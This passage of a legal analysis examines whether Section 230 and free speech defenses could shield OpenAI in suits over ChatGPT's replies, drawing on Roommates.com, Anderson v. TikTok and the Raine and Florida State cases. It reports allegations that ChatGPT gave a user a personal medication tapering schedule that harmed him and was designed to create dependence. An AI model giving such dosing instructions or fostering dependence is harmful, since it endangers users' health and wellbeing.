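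*Winter* doesn't bind Rosenthal's judge either. The Ninth Circuit was applying California negligence law, and California's courts have final authority over what that law means.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 normally blocks a claim when all three of these conditions are true:

- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service
- the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information
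- another person or company provided that information

ChatGPT very likely meets the first condition, since millions of people reach OpenAI's computers through it. The dispute is mostly about the last.

#### Who provided the advice?

If a patient posts bad dosing advice on Facebook, Section 230 protects Facebook because the patient wrote it. But nobody outside OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's replies to Rosenthal. The statute removes protection from anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so OpenAI could lose the defense even if it isn't the only author.

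The plaintiffs in a suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University contend that ChatGPT performs reasoning and analysis and is not a "passive repository" for other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) supports them. The website made its users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to match them with roommates. The court held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Rosenthal may have supplied his symptoms, but it would be ChatGPT's instruction about what to do with his medication that made the advice unlawful.

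Justice Gorsuch seemed to have the same doubt in 2023, when he suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated text might go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and therefore fall outside Section 230. His remark isn't binding, but it is a discouraging sign for OpenAI.

#### The contrary argument

OpenAI could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. The law firm Houston Harbaugh writes in *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* that developers would make this argument by comparing their systems to search engines or summarization tools that draw on existing information. Courts have often protected search engines that display short extracts from other websites.

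The argument is plausible when ChatGPT repeats a drug's label or summarizes a web page, but much weaker when it writes a personal dosing schedule. The general idea of tapering may have come from medical websites, but the instruction that Rosenthal take three quarters of a tablet on Monday did not. Similarly, a doctor's prescriptions are her own work even though she learned from other people's books.

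The more OpenAI insists that ChatGPT's replies are its own protected speech, the harder it becomes to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where it treated the app's video recommendations as TikTok's own speech and denied them Section 230 protection. OpenAI could avoid a direct contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, but that would be a less natural free speech argument.

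#### Claims about design

Even if Section 230 covered the text, some claims could still proceed. In the Los Angeles social media cases, Judge Kuhl allowed the negligence claim to continue because several of its theories did not depend on publishing users' posts. The later *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024) notes that she had also found that some allegations could be read as attempting to hold the companies liable for third-party content.

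A claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT to create dependence resembles the claims against social media companies that survived, while a claim about one wrong sentence is closer to a claim about publishing. Even so, Rosenthal starts from a better position than the plaintiffs in those cases, because the social media companies were displaying other people's posts.

### Has OpenAI raised either defense?

OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense, though not yet in any reported response to Rosenthal. Its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco, reportedly argued that Section 230 blocked their claims. The answer put more emphasis on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Defendants often list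 every defense they might need in an answer, so the mention of Section 230 doesn't show how much OpenAI expects it to help.

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the Florida State suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the victim's widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, so OpenAI has evidently made a free speech argument there too. Press accounts report no ruling on it.

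Character Technologies also led with the First Amendment in its January 2025 motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a reply that a chatbot composed for one user. If OpenAI raises Section 230 in a demurrer to Rosenthal's complaint, the judge could rule on it before either side produces the full chat logs. The free speech defense would be harder to resolve that early, because it may depend on whether ChatGPT gave Rosenthal general information or told him what to take.
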